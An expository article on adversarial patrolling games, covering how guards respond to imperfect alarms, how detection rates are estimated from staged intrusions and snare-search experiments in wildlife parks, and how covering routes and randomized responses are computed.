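# Patrolling with imperfect alarms and imperfect detection

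## How patrolling games work and how detection fails

A patrolling game is a mathematical model of a contest between a guard and an attacker. The guard has more places to protect than it can watch at once, so it moves among them. The attacker studies those movements and picks where and when to strike. Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and operations research use these games to plan patrols for park rangers, border guards, security staff and mobile robots. Patrolling games are a type of security game. Police have used security games to place checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport.

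Guards seldom work without alarms or sensors. At Expo 2015 in Milan, which drew about 100,000 visits a day, 700 guards worked alongside 4,000 surveillance cameras and 400 metal detectors, as Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti report in *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (2017). These devices can miss attacks, raise false alarms, or show only roughly where an attack is happening. A guard can also walk past an intruder without noticing. An attacker who plans will choose the place and time at which these faults help most, so average failure rates are misleading, although a planner could use them if break-ins were accidents.

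### The board and the rules

Most of the models share a basic structure, and the version in Basilico and colleagues is typical. The area is represented as a graph, which is a set of points with edges joining those a patroller can walk between directly. Time runs in turns, and crossing an edge takes one turn unless the planner gives it a longer travel time. Some points are targets. Each target t has a value π(t), above 0 and at most 1, and an attack time d(t), the number of turns an attack on it takes. In a game reserve, a target could be one sector of the park. Its value could reflect the number of animals likely to be there, and its attack time could be how long poachers need to finish a hunt.

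Both players act simultaneously each turn. The patroller moves to a neighbouring point or stays where it is. The attacker sees where the patroller is and either waits or begins an attack, which it may do only once. The attacker reaches its target t instantly, an assumption chosen as the worst case for the defence. If the patroller gets to the target within d(t) turns of the start of the attack, it catches the attacker, who gains nothing. Otherwise, the attacker gains π(t) and the defender's score falls from 1 to 1 − π(t). An attacker who waits forever also gains nothing, so the defender scores the same for deterring an attacker as for catching one.

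The attacker sees the patroller, but the patroller sees the attacker only after finding it. *A Formal Framework for Mobile Robot Patrolling in Arbitrary Environments with Adversaries* (2009), an early general treatment, notes that the patroller must choose its next step without knowing whether the attacker is already inside a target or still waiting.

A small layout makes the rules concrete. It is an invented illustration, and the numbers for it are calculations made for this purpose, not published results. Four points lie on a line, one step apart:

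A — B — w — C

A, B and C are targets, each with an attack time of 2 turns. A and B are worth 1, and C is worth 0.3. The point w is only a place to pass through. Most of what happens in this layout follows from the distance between A and C, which is three steps, one more than a patroller can take during an attack.

### An attacker who watches and waits

*Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus, 2014) gives a simple example of how an intruder benefits from watching a patrol. Four evenly spaced robots circle a closed 100-metre fence at one metre a second, so a robot passes each spot every 25 seconds. This patrol is perfect by the usual measure, frequency of visits, because no other arrangement visits the least-visited spot more often. But an intruder who has watched the patrol and needs 20 seconds to get through can succeed every time by starting just after a robot passes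 and finishing five seconds before the next one arrives.

The remedy is to make the robots turn at random. At each step they all carry on with probability p or all turn round with probability 1 − p. The probability of catching an intruder at each segment of the fence depends on p, and the best p is the one that maximizes this probability at the weakest segment. With 16 segments between neighbouring robots, the best p was above 0.8 for every intrusion time tested, so the robots would turn round on fewer than one step in five on average.

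Randomness helps only when an intrusion takes longer than about half the gap between visits but less than the full gap. If it takes the full gap or longer, a fixed circuit catches every intruder. If it takes less than about half the gap, some segment is always too far for any robot to reach in time from either side, so no choice of p helps.

The attacker's ability to wait matters as much as its ability to observe the patroller. In *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games*, Kůr, Musil and Řehák (2025) let the game run without end, so the attacker can wait for the best opportunity. In their example, three targets each lie one step from a central hub and take 6 turns to attack. A patroller who visits them in rotation, passing through the hub each time, returns to each target every 6 turns and catches every attack. If one target's attack time is shortened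 to 4 turns and the other two are lengthened to 8, the same tour fails completely, because the attacker can strike the 4-turn target as the patroller leaves and finish two turns before the patroller returns. The patroller can fix this by going back to the 4-turn target after each visit to either of the others. This tour takes 8 turns, but it never leaves a target alone for longer than its attack time.

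A repeated tour with that property is a covering cycle. If a covering cycle exists for all the targets and the patroller never overlooks an attack, no attack can succeed and the patroller does not need to be unpredictable. Following the cycle can require some memory, because the right next step from the hub depends on where the patroller has just been.

Few real attackers know this much. In the survey *Recent Trends in Robotic Patrolling*, Basilico (2022) describes newer models in which the attacker watches only one target or has limited time to observe, and criticises the field for idealised assumptions about attackers. The all-seeing attacker is still useful to model because a less informed attacker with the same aims can gain no more against the same patrol.

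### Committing to a patrol

A patroller whose opponent studies it has in effect moved first. Game theorists call this commitment, or a Stackelberg game, in which a leader fixes a strategy and a follower learns it and responds as well as it can. If the strategy is mixed, meaning it assigns probabilities to actions, the follower learns the probabilities but not which action the leader will take next.

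Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a simple game to show that commitment can be an advantage. The leader chooses Up or Down, and the follower chooses Left or Right. Up gives the leader one point more than Down whatever the follower does, so the leader plays Up when both choose at the same time. The follower expects this and plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower does better with Right, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, the follower still prefers Right, and the leader averages 2.49. The leader would lose that gain if the follower saw the randomly drawn move before choosing, because the follower would then respond to the move itself.

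The patrolling game above is simpler, because what one side wins the other loses. Its payoffs add up to 1 instead of 0, but a constant makes no difference to anyone's choices, and the theory of zero-sum games applies. Suppose the patroller commits to a strategy σ. The attacker picks the reply that is best for itself, which in a zero-sum game is also the reply that is worst for the patroller. The patroller can therefore count on its worst-case score under σ and nothing more, so it should choose the σ whose worst case is best. That is the definition of a maxmin strategy. From the attacker's side, with G(σ, a) for its expected gain when it answers σ with plan a, the same quantity reads:

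V = min over σ of [ max over a of G(σ, a) ]

V is the attacker's value, which the defender wants to keep low. *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2015) proves that a best patrol exists for every problem of the kind it studies, in which all targets count equally.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the order of commitment does not matter in a finite two-player zero-sum game, so the leader gets as much by revealing its mixed strategy as by keeping it secret. An attacker who learns the probabilities behind the patrol therefore does no better than it could have done by playing well without them. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) extends part of this result to security games that are not zero-sum. In those games too, the defender's minimax strategies are exactly its Nash equilibrium strategies, which are those it could play in a stable outcome when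 both sides choose simultaneously.

An attacker who can see the patroller's position, however, learns how the random draws have come out so far, and only the future moves remain uncertain. The small layout shows how much the patroller loses as a result.

### The layout without alarms

If the patroller alternates between A and B, it reaches either one within two turns of an attack, even if the attack begins at the moment the patroller leaves. It never visits C, so the attacker chooses C and gains 0.3.

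No patrol does better, and the proof is short. Take any strategy, random or not, and let r be the probability that it ever brings the patroller to C. The attacker waits. If the patroller turns up at C, the attacker strikes A, three steps away with two turns to spare for the attack, and gains 1 for certain. If the patroller has still not come to C after a very long time, the attacker strikes C. The chance that the first visit to C falls in just those two turns shrinks towards zero as the wait grows, so this attack brings in practically the full 0.3. Taken together, the attacker can get as close as it likes to

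r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.7r,

which is smallest when r is 0. Protecting C even occasionally costs more than C is worth. The attacker's value without alarms is 0.3.

If the attacker knows the patroller's strategy but never sees the patroller, the patroller can choose its route once, at random and in secret. With probability 3/13 it stays at C permanently, and otherwise it alternates permanently between A and B. An attack on A or B then succeeds with probability 3/13. An attack on C gains 0.3 × 10/13, which is also 3/13, or about 0.23. This strategy is useless against an attacker who can watch, because seeing the patroller at C reveals that A will stay unguarded. So at least 0.07 of the 0.3 that the attacker gains when it can watch is due to seeing the patroller.

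### What an alarm system adds

Basilico and colleagues describe an alarm system by a set of signals S and a table of probabilities p(s | t) that the system gives signal s when target t is under attack. The table has two more entries, one for no signal during an attack and one for a signal when no attack is under way. At each turn, the patroller learns whether there is a signal and then chooses its move.

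The table gives the probability of each signal when a given target is attacked. To infer the target from a signal, the patroller also needs to know how often the attacker chooses each target. For example, a camera might give the signal "left side" in 80% of attacks on A and 20% of attacks on C. If the attacker chooses A and C equally often, the signal means an attack on A with probability 0.8. If the attacker chooses C nine times in ten, that probability falls to about 0.31. The attacker chooses with the camera's weaknesses in mind, so the response to an alarm is itself a game, and a patroller who treats the signal as plain evidence ignores the opponent's strategy.

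In the best case, each target has its own signal, which sounds immediately whenever that target is attacked and at no other time. In the small layout, the patroller can then wait at B as its post, the fixed place from which it answers alarms. It needs one turn to reach A and two to reach C, and each target allows two turns for a response, so the attacker gains 0. Waiting at w would work equally well, but waiting at A or C would not, because they are too far from each other. Perfect alarms thus reduce the attacker's value from 0.3 to 0. Basilico and colleagues prove that waiting at the best post is optimal in general when the system neither misses attacks nor raises false alarms.

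### Four ways for detection to fail

A missed alarm is an attack that sets off no signal, which happens with probability α, the missed-alarm rate. The patroller waiting at B then has no reason to move, so if the target is A, the attacker gains 1. A moving patroller might have come across the attack, which is the argument for patrolling even when alarms exist.

A false alarm is a signal with no attack under way, and the false-alarm rate φ is the probability of one in any given turn. Responding to a false alarm wastes a trip, but the larger loss comes from the attacker watching the patroller make it. For example, a false alarm at C draws the patroller from B to the end of the line, which leaves A open to attack while the patroller is at C.

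*Introducing Alarms in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Munoz de Cote, Stranders and colleagues, 2013) brought missed alarms and false alarms into patrolling games together. Each alarm covers a single target and has a rate for each kind of error. The intruder sees the patroller and which alarms are active, so it can wait for a false alarm. Unlike in the game above, each player has its own valuation of every target, and the intruder incurs a penalty if captured. The maxmin shortcut does not hold in general for such payoffs, so the paper computes the best commitment separately for each reply the intruder might make.

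Under location uncertainty, the alarm sounds for a real attack but doesn't identify the target. A drone that spots a pickup truck in a closed part of a reserve shows that poachers have arrived, but not which sector they are heading for. Suppose the small layout has a single siren for all three targets. From B, the patroller can check A in one turn, but it then reaches C only on the fourth; if it goes to C first, it reaches A on the fifth. A covering route is an order of visits that reaches each of its targets within that target's attack time, and here no covering route from B includes both A and C. *Strategic Guard Placement for Optimal Response to Alarms in Security Games* (Basilico and Gatti, 2014) introduced alarms of this kind, with one guard at a fixed post and no missed or false alarms. *A Security Game Combining Patrolling and Alarm–Triggered Responses* (Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti,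 2016) added missed alarms to location uncertainty by treating silence as one more signal, with the same probability α for every target.

For the small layout, the three alarm errors look like this when each occurs alone:

| Alarm system | During an attack on A | With no attack under way |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | signal for A | silence |
| Missed alarms | signal for A with probability 1 − α, silence with probability α | silence |
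| False alarms | signal for A | silence with probability 1 − φ, some signal with probability φ |
| Location uncertainty | one siren, the same for A, B and C | silence |

The table has no row for overlooked attacks because they are the patroller's fault rather than the alarms': the patroller reaches the right place in time but fails to notice the attack. The visit detection probability q is the chance that a visit to a place under attack reveals the attack, and 1 − q is the overlook probability. The basic models set q to 1. Agmon, Kraus and Kaminka dropped that assumption in 2008 for robots that patrol an open fence, in *Multi-Robot Fence Patrol in Adversarial Domains*. Their follow-up, *Uncertainties in Adversarial Patrol*, describes the fence paper as a first attempt at the problem. When q is 1, only the first visit to a target during an attack matters. When q is below 1, a later visit can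 catch an attack that an earlier one missed. If each visit has an independent chance q of detection, n visits within the attack time catch the attacker with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so two visits at q = 0.7 give 0.91. Independence is a strong assumption, because an intruder well hidden on one visit is probably well hidden on the next. Kůr and colleagues allow q to differ from target to target and call such targets "blind".

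In the small layout, missed alarms, false alarms and location uncertainty all leave the attacker's value between the two baselines, 0 and 0.3. The value can't exceed 0.3 because the patroller can always ignore the alarms and alternate between A and B. That limit no longer holds if the patroller can overlook an attack during a visit. When the patroller alternates between A and B, each attack there meets exactly one visit, so at q = 0.6 the attacker can gain 0.4 at either place, which is more than C is worth.

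## Estimating how often alarms and patrols fail

The patrolling game treats the missed-alarm rate α, the false-alarm rate φ and the visit detection probability q as known, but planners have to measure them. They mostly test alarms by staging intrusions and counting how many the sensors miss. Patrols over large areas are harder to test, and most of the evidence about them comes from rangers' patrol records, which contain only the attacks that rangers found.

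### Staged intrusions

A quick check can show that an alarm works but not how often it fails, since a sensor that trips for one guard could still miss one intruder in five. *Gathering Performance Data* (2006), training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, calls these checks operability tests. Guards might run them every shift on the metal detectors and on a quarter of a perimeter's sectors. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, notes in a guide to perimeter alarms that a guard on a routine patrol can do the check by crossing the alarmed segment, but that testing the probability of detection usually takes more elaborate work.

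Suppose a team stages 30 intrusions and the alarm misses three. The estimated miss rate α is 3/30, or 10%. The exact 95% interval runs from 2.1% to 26.5%, because three or more misses would happen only 2.5% of the time at the lower rate, as would three or fewer at the higher rate. If the alarm had detected all 30 intrusions, the team could conclude with 95% confidence only that α is below about 10%.

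Whether such a wide interval matters depends on the decision. In the small layout with missed alarms as the only fault, a patroller waiting at B lets the attacker gain α, the miss rate, by striking A. By calculation, waiting is the better plan until α reaches 0.3, the value of C. The whole interval lies below 0.3, so 30 trials are enough for this decision. If C were worth 0.2, the better plan would change at α = 0.2, which is inside the interval. A sensor that misses one intrusion in five would produce three or fewer misses in 30 trials about 12% of the time, so the planner can't rule out a miss rate that high.

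Wrongly patrolling, however, would help the attacker more than wrongly waiting. If the true rate is 27%, waiting gives the attacker 0.27 and patrolling gives 0.2. If the true rate is 2%, waiting gives 0.02 and patrolling still gives 0.2. A planner who has to decide today should probably wait at B. A planner who can run 70 more trials might learn which choice is better, since ten misses in 100 would narrow the interval to roughly 5% to 18%.

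This assumes that every trial has the same chance of a miss. Suppose ten of the 30 trials took place in rain, and all three misses were among those ten. The miss rate in rain is then 30%, with an interval from 7% to 65%, and an attacker who can wait for rain faces that rate, not the 10% average. The measured miss rate will also be too low if the guard testing the alarm always crosses upright, in daylight, at the same spot.

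False alarms are easier to count, because every turn without an attack is a trial. Twelve alarms in 1,000 such turns give an estimate of 1.2% for φ, with an interval from about 0.6% to 2.1%. But someone has to investigate each alarm, and if an intruder trips a sensor and leaves before the guard arrives, the log will probably show a false alarm.

### Hiding snares for rangers to find

To measure q, researchers have staged attacks for patrols to find. The best experiments use wire snares, loops of cable that poachers hide where animals pass. A snare keeps working after the poacher has gone, so a patrol has to find the snare itself.

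In *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring* (2018), O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues had teams hide 115 dummy snares and snare lines, made of plastic string, in 22 one-square-kilometre plots in a Cambodian wildlife sanctuary. Two other teams then searched each plot separately, each walking about two kilometres. The first searches found 21 of the 115 and the second found 25, so q was about 0.2. The detection rate was 26% in dense evergreen forest and 15% in mixed forest, although the researchers had expected evergreen forest to hide snares better.

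*Experimentally assessing the effect of search effort on snare detectability* (Ibbett, Milner-Gulland and Beale, 2020) reports a larger experiment in the same sanctuary, with 886 dummy snares. Teams searched each quarter-square-kilometre plot three times, for 15 to 90 minutes each time. They made 535 detections out of 2,661 chances, which is again 20%. On a first search, the fitted probability of finding a given snare rose from about 8% after 15 minutes to 20% after an hour and 30% after an hour and a half. Three individuals made over 40% of the detections. So q depends on search effort and on who is searching, as well as on the place. These estimates may also be too high for ordinary patrols, because the searchers knew there were snares to find.

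In the same experiment, repeated searches were not independent. Searchers found 17% of the snares that no earlier team had found, 33% of those that one earlier team had found, and 54% of those that two had found. Three independent searches that each found 20% of the snares would together find 49% of them, but the real searches found 42%. Ibbett and colleagues suggest that earlier searchers left footprints and cut branches for later ones to follow, but the same pattern would appear if some snares were better hidden than others.

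### Records that leave out unseen attacks

Few parks can afford such experiments everywhere, but many have years of patrol records. In these records, "no sign found" can mean that the patrol missed an attack. Suppose that 30% of the cells on a park's map contain snares in a given month and that q is 0.2. After one fruitless visit to a cell, the probability that it contains snares falls only from 30% to 26%. After five independent fruitless visits, it is still 12%.

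Recorded crime therefore depends on patrol effort. If rangers visit one such cell once a month and another five times, they will record poaching in the first in 6% of months and in the second in about 20%, although both face the same risk. A planner who treats these records as the true rates of poaching will send even more patrols to the second cell, which will widen the gap in recorded poaching.

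*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reports that in three parks, two in Uganda and one in Cambodia, rangers recorded illegal activity more often in cells where they covered more kilometres. This could be partly because rangers patrol more where they rightly expect trouble. At Srepok in Cambodia, where rangers patrol by motorbike, only 0.36% of the records were positive, compared with 14.3% at Murchison Falls in Uganda. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is due to fewer snares and how much to faster patrols.

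Repeated visits offer a way to estimate attacks and detection separately. Ecologists developed the method, called occupancy modelling, for surveys that overlook some of the animals present. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, apply it to snares. Let r be the probability that a cell is under attack during a month, and qⱼ the probability that visit j reveals an attack if there is one. Let yⱼ be 1 if that visit found a sign and 0 if it did not. The likelihood of a month's results in one cell is

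L = (1 − r) × 1[no sign on any visit] + r × ∏ⱼ qⱼ^yⱼ (1 − qⱼ)^(1 − yⱼ)

The first term covers a cell with no attack, where no visit can find anything. The bracketed indicator equals 1 if every visit found nothing and 0 otherwise. The second term covers a cell under attack, where visit j detects the attack with probability qⱼ and misses it with probability 1 − qⱼ. For three visits that find nothing, all with the same q, the formula gives (1 − r) + r(1 − q)³. If only the middle visit found something, it gives r × q(1 − q)². Fitting the model means choosing r and q, or the formulas that compute them from terrain and patrol effort, to maximize the product of L over all cells and months.

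Estimating both the attack rate and q, the chance that a visit to an attacked cell finds signs, requires at least two visits per cell. An attack rate of 60% with q at 0.1 and an attack rate of 10% with q at 0.6 both predict signs in 6% of cells, so single visits cannot distinguish them, however many cells rangers visit. Suppose rangers visit 1,000 cells twice and find signs on both visits in 12 cells and on exactly one visit in 96. Each round of visits then found signs in 60 cells on average. The other round also found signs in 12 of those 60, so q is 0.2. Each round therefore found a fifth of the attacked cells, which puts the total at 300, nearly three times the 108 in the records.

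The arithmetic relies on three assumptions: the attack lasts the whole month, rangers never record a sign where there was no attack, and visits are independent. The Cambodian experiments cast doubt on the last one. In the experiment by O'Kelly and colleagues, eleven snares turned up in both searches. The standard two-visit calculation therefore estimates the total as 21 × 25 / 11, or about 48 snares, when there were 115, and puts q at around 0.5 instead of 0.2. If the searches had been independent, only about five snares would have turned up twice, but the teams' routes tended to overlap on existing trails. A model fitted to repeated visits is therefore likely to overestimate q unless its formula for q accounts for whatever makes some snares easier to find. A planner can guard against this by taking q from an experiment with hidden snares and estimating only r from the records.

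### Models fitted to ranger records

The first security-game model to separate attack from detection in real poaching data was CAPTURE. Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, fitted it to 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, divided into more than 2,500 cells of one square kilometre. It has two linked formulas:

P(attack) = σ(λ · [attack in the previous period, patrol coverage, terrain, 1])

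P(sign found | attack) = patrol coverage × σ(w · [terrain, 1])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, λ and w are lists of weights to be learned, and "terrain" stands for seven features such as slope, animal density and distance to roads. Since nobody knows where and when attacks really happened, the fitting procedure uses the current weights to estimate the probability of an attack in each cell and period, adjusts the weights to fit those probabilities, and repeats.

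Nguyen and colleagues trained CAPTURE on several years of data at a time and tested it on the next year. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random cell with recorded poaching above a random cell without it. Guessing scores 0.5. CAPTURE averaged about 0.74, while an earlier model with no allowance for signs that rangers miss averaged about 0.57. A version of CAPTURE without the memory of past attacks reached 0.71, so memory accounts for only a small part of the gain.

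These scores measure how well a model predicts what rangers will find. Planners also want to know where the attacks are. Kar, Ford and colleagues found in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* that CAPTURE was unreliable for this. Its attack formula sometimes gave 80% of cells a nearly 100% chance of attack. The records constrain only the product of the attack and detection probabilities, so a detection probability that is too low can offset an attack probability that is too high. Replacing the detection formula with a simpler curve, 1 − e^(−βc) for patrol effort c, did not help.

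Kar and colleagues switched to INTERCEPT, which forecasts attacks by a vote among five decision trees, without a separate formula for detection. On the 2015 records, 63% of the cells INTERCEPT flagged had recorded poaching, compared with 13% for CAPTURE. However, it flagged 41% of the cells with recorded poaching, compared with 63% for CAPTURE. The test was easier than real use would be because the researchers removed about 10% of the test data as contradictory. They also still treated recorded signs of poaching as the truth.

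A compromise is to keep simple classifiers but discount the weakest evidence. *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data* (Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues, 2018) does this with iWare-E, which trains a series of classifiers on different selections of the records. The first uses every record. The next drops negative records from cells where rangers walked less than half a kilometre, and later classifiers raise that cut-off, up to 7.5 kilometres. Every classifier keeps all the positive records, because a snare is evidence of poaching however short the patrol that found it. The forecast for a cell is a weighted vote of the classifiers suited to its level of patrol effort.

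Gholami and colleagues reported AUCs between 0.83 and 0.93 for the best version at Murchison Falls. Xu and colleagues tested a refined version on the same park and years and got 0.68 to 0.71. They trained on fewer years and left out the current season's patrol effort, which a planner can't know exactly in advance. Gholami and colleagues have also issued a corrected version of their paper, so the lower figures are safer to rely on. The method still raised AUC by an average of 0.10 across all the parks and classifiers in Xu and colleagues' comparison.

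WildFlow, a 2025 model from Kong and colleagues, returns to an explicit detection formula. A generative network starts from the forecast of a simple linear model and adjusts it using the terrain and patrol effort in neighbouring cells, while a separate component estimates the chance of detection on each visit. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks the rare poached cells above the others. WildFlow averaged 0.41 at Murchison Falls, compared with 0.38 for the best alternative. Without the detection component, it fell to 0.30. Some of that drop may reflect the loss of information about how far rangers walked that month, since the test again counts recorded poaching.

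Field tests avoid part of this problem by sending rangers to places they would otherwise neglect. Kar and colleagues chose two rarely patrolled areas of about nine square kilometres each in Queen Elizabeth park. In a month, rangers found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten antelope snares, and recorded about ten times the usual number of findings. Xu and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the test had no control group. Gholami and Ford then ran a controlled test in Uganda. Rangers found more snares where the model predicted more activity, but only 9% of the test areas counted as high-risk.

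Xu and colleagues tested a model's risk predictions in high-, medium- and low-risk areas of Murchison Falls and Srepok. Rangers found poaching in 38 cells at Murchison Falls and removed over 1,000 snares from Srepok in one month. They found no snares in Srepok's low-risk areas, despite similar effort there. Such a test needs equal effort across areas, because rangers would otherwise find more snares where they walked more, regardless of the model's predictions. Kong and colleagues plan to balance effort in the same way in pilots in Uganda and Nigeria, and to withhold the risk scores from the rangers.

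### When attackers adapt

All these estimates describe past attackers, whose behavior may change in response to patrols. If a new patrol based on a risk map deters poachers from one cell, some will move to the next, and the map will be wrong. There is some evidence for this problem. Xu and colleagues had up to 18 years of data for each park but trained on only three, because older years were less predictive. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, the weight on patrol coverage for one type of poaching went from −0.7 in 2011 to −17.39 in 2014. They take this as a sign that patrols came to influence poachers more, though such a large change could also mean that the fit is unstable.

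One response is to update the model of poachers as new data arrive and recompute the patrols each time, as Yang, Ford and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection*. This works if poachers change their behaviour more slowly than the planner learns it. Kar, Fang and colleagues instead build the adaptation into the model, so that an attacker's next choice depends on which of its earlier attacks succeeded. Their model could predict a shift before it appears in the records, but it requires estimating more behaviour from data that are already sparse.

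The patrolling game assumes that the attacker always makes the best reply, so it needs the error rates but not past attack frequencies. The error rates should be more stable than attack frequencies, since the undergrowth in a cell hides a snare equally well however often poachers choose that cell. But they can still change if poachers learn to hide snares better or intruders learn which stretch of fence has the weakest sensor. Testers who know the system and are trying to beat it should therefore carry out some of the staged intrusions.

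## Answering an alarm that does not name the target

Once a planner knows how the alarms behave, it can decide what the patroller should do when one sounds. If the alarm covers several targets and the patroller can't reach them all in time, the patroller has to choose which ones to save. Basilico and Gatti studied this problem with alarms that each cover a fixed group of targets. Basilico and colleagues generalised it to signals whose probabilities vary by target, and called it the signal response game. The alarms' only fault in both versions is location uncertainty.

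The game starts with the patroller at some point v, where the attacker can see it. The attacker strikes a target t, and the alarm system gives signal s with probability p(s | t). The attacker can't switch targets after striking, and the patroller learns nothing useful after hearing s until it finds the attacker or runs out of time, so it may as well choose its whole route when it hears s. Where it went before reaching v doesn't affect what it can reach now, so a planner can solve the game separately for each v.

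### One siren for three targets

Suppose the targets in the small layout, A — B — w — C, share a single siren, and the patroller waits at B. From there it can save B and only one of A and C. If it always runs to A, the attacker strikes C and gains 0.3, the same as with no alarms. If it always runs to C, the attacker strikes A and gains 1.

The patroller does better by choosing at random. Let x be the probability that it goes to A. An attack on A then gains 1 − x on average, and an attack on C gains 0.3x. Raising x lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

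1 − x = 0.3x, which gives x = 10/13, or about 0.77.

By this calculation, the siren lowers the attacker's value from 0.3 to 3/13, or about 0.23, and exact alarms would lower it to 0.

The attacker's value was also 3/13 when the patroller had no alarms but could choose its route in secret. In both cases the patroller chooses at random whether to protect A or C, and the attacker has to strike without knowing which it chose. A siren makes this possible even when the attacker can see the patroller, because the patroller doesn't have to choose until the attack has begun.

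The patroller should therefore make the random draw only after the siren sounds. If the patroller drew each morning and the attacker learned the result, the attacker could strike whichever target the patroller would neglect. The attacker would gain 6/13 on average, or 1 if it waited for a day when the patroller was going to C.

The attacker's best strategy is to strike A with probability 3/13 and C with probability 10/13. So when both sides play well, most sirens come from C and the patroller mostly runs to A. If the patroller relied on the record of past attacks and ran to C instead, the attacker would switch to A, which is worth more than three times as much.

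### Routes that arrive in time

With more targets, the planner first has to work out what the patroller can reach. Write ω(x, y) for the number of turns on the shortest path from x to y. On a route that visits targets t₁, t₂ and so on from v, the patroller arrives at the i-th target after

a(tᵢ) = ω(v, t₁) + ω(t₁, t₂) + … + ω(tᵢ₋₁, tᵢ)

turns. A covering route is therefore one with a(tᵢ) ≤ d(tᵢ) for every target on it, though it may leave out some of the targets that the signal covers. A covering set is a set of targets that some covering route visits. *Multi-resource defensive strategies for patrolling games with alarm systems* (2016) extends the definition to several patrollers by giving each one its own route.

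Both players' payoffs depend only on whether the patroller reaches the attacked target in time, so the order of visits matters only for determining which sets of targets the patroller can reach in time. With ten targets, this shortens the list from nearly ten million routes, counting those that skip some targets, to at most 1,024 sets.

Two dominance rules shorten the list of covering routes further. If two routes cover the same set of targets, the planner can keep only the one that finishes sooner. If one route covers every target that another does and at least one more, the planner can drop the smaller route, because the patroller never has a reason to prefer it. From B in the small layout, only {A, B} and {B, C} remain.

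How much the second rule helps depends on the map. If one route covers all ten targets, only one of the 1,024 sets remains. If the patroller can cover any five targets but never six, 252 sets remain. With more targets, that number grows exponentially.

### Building the sets one target at a time

Basilico and colleagues find the covering sets by dynamic programming. Their algorithm starts from the empty set and builds larger sets from smaller ones by adding one target at a time. For each set and each possible last target, it records the smallest number of turns the patroller needs.

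Suppose the patroller has covered a set of targets and stands at t after c turns. The algorithm adds a new target u under three conditions:

1. The set does not already contain u.
2. The patroller can go straight from t to u and arrive in time, so c + ω(t, u) ≤ d(u).
3. The path from t to u does not pass another uncovered target that the patroller would reach in time.

The third condition avoids wasted work. If the patroller would save another target on its way to u, the algorithm adds that target first and then u, so it misses no useful set. If the patroller would reach that target too late to save it, the algorithm can add u directly.

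For example, if the attack time at C is 4 turns instead of 2 and the patroller is at w, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

| Covered so far | Position and time | Targets it can add | Targets it can't add |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | w, turn 0 | B on turn 1, C on turn 1 | A, because the patroller would save B on the way |
| {B} | B, turn 1 | A on turn 2, C on turn 3 | none |
| {C} | C, turn 1 | none | B on turn 3 and A on turn 4 are too late |
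| {A, B} | A, turn 2 | none | C on turn 5 is too late |
| {B, C} | C, turn 3 | none | A on turn 6 is too late |

The final list is again {A, B} and {B, C}. Both contain {B}, but the algorithm can't delete {B} when it finds {A, B}, because it also builds {B, C} from {B}. It therefore only marks dominated sets as it goes and removes them at the end.

If the patroller stands at B instead, it covers B immediately, reaches A on turn 1 and C on turn 4, just in time. This single route protects every target, so the attacker gains 0. If the patroller stands at w, one step away, the attacker still gains 3/13.

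For n targets under one signal, the worst-case running time of the basic search grows in proportion to n²2ⁿ. Marking the dominated sets and recording the routes raises this to n⁵2ⁿ. The exponential factor, 2ⁿ, limits the method.

### Setting the probabilities

Given the list of routes, a linear program finds the best probabilities. A linear program minimizes or maximizes a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums, and standard software solves it quickly unless it is very large. Let σₛ(r) be the probability that the patroller takes route r after signal s. Let U(r, t) be 0 if route r covers target t, and π(t) if it doesn't. The program is:

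minimize g, subject to

Σₛ p(s | t) Σᵣ σₛ(r) U(r, t) ≤ g for every target t

Σᵣ σₛ(r) = 1 for every signal s

σₛ(r) ≥ 0 for every signal s and route r

The left side of the first constraint is the attacker's average gain from striking t. Since g must be at least that large for every target, minimizing g minimizes the attacker's best average gain. The other constraints ensure that the σₛ(r) are valid probabilities. For the single siren, the first constraint becomes 1 − x ≤ g for A and 0.3x ≤ g for C, which is the calculation above.

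The program handles partly informative signals in the same way. In the original layout, the camera from the earlier example could replace the siren. It gives "left side" in 80% of attacks on A and 20% of attacks on C, and "right side" otherwise. If the patroller at B trusted the camera, going to A on "left side" and to C on "right side", the attacker would strike A and succeed whenever the camera gave the wrong side, for an average gain of 0.2.

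The patroller's best response is to go to A whenever the camera gives "left side", and with probability 7/22 (about 0.32) when it gives "right side". This lowers the attacker's value to 3/22 (about 0.14). The patroller should sometimes go to A despite a "right side" signal because A is worth so much more than C.

A best strategy can be simple to carry out, although the right routes are hard to find. Basilico and colleagues note that, for a given signal, some best strategy chooses at random among no more routes than there are targets. With ten targets, a guard would need a card listing at most ten routes and their probabilities.

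### Why large alarm zones are hard

The signal response game is NP-hard even when there is only one signal and the map is a tree (a connected map without loops). If an algorithm could always solve the game in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, it could also be used to solve a large family of other problems in polynomial time. No such algorithm is known for those problems.

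The proof starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Basilico and colleagues convert it into a patrolling problem on a star-shaped map with one arm for each number. The arm for the number γ has an inner target γ turns from the hub and an outer target γ turns beyond that. If H is half the sum of all the numbers, an attack takes 6H − 3γ turns at the inner target and 10H − 2γ turns at the outer one.

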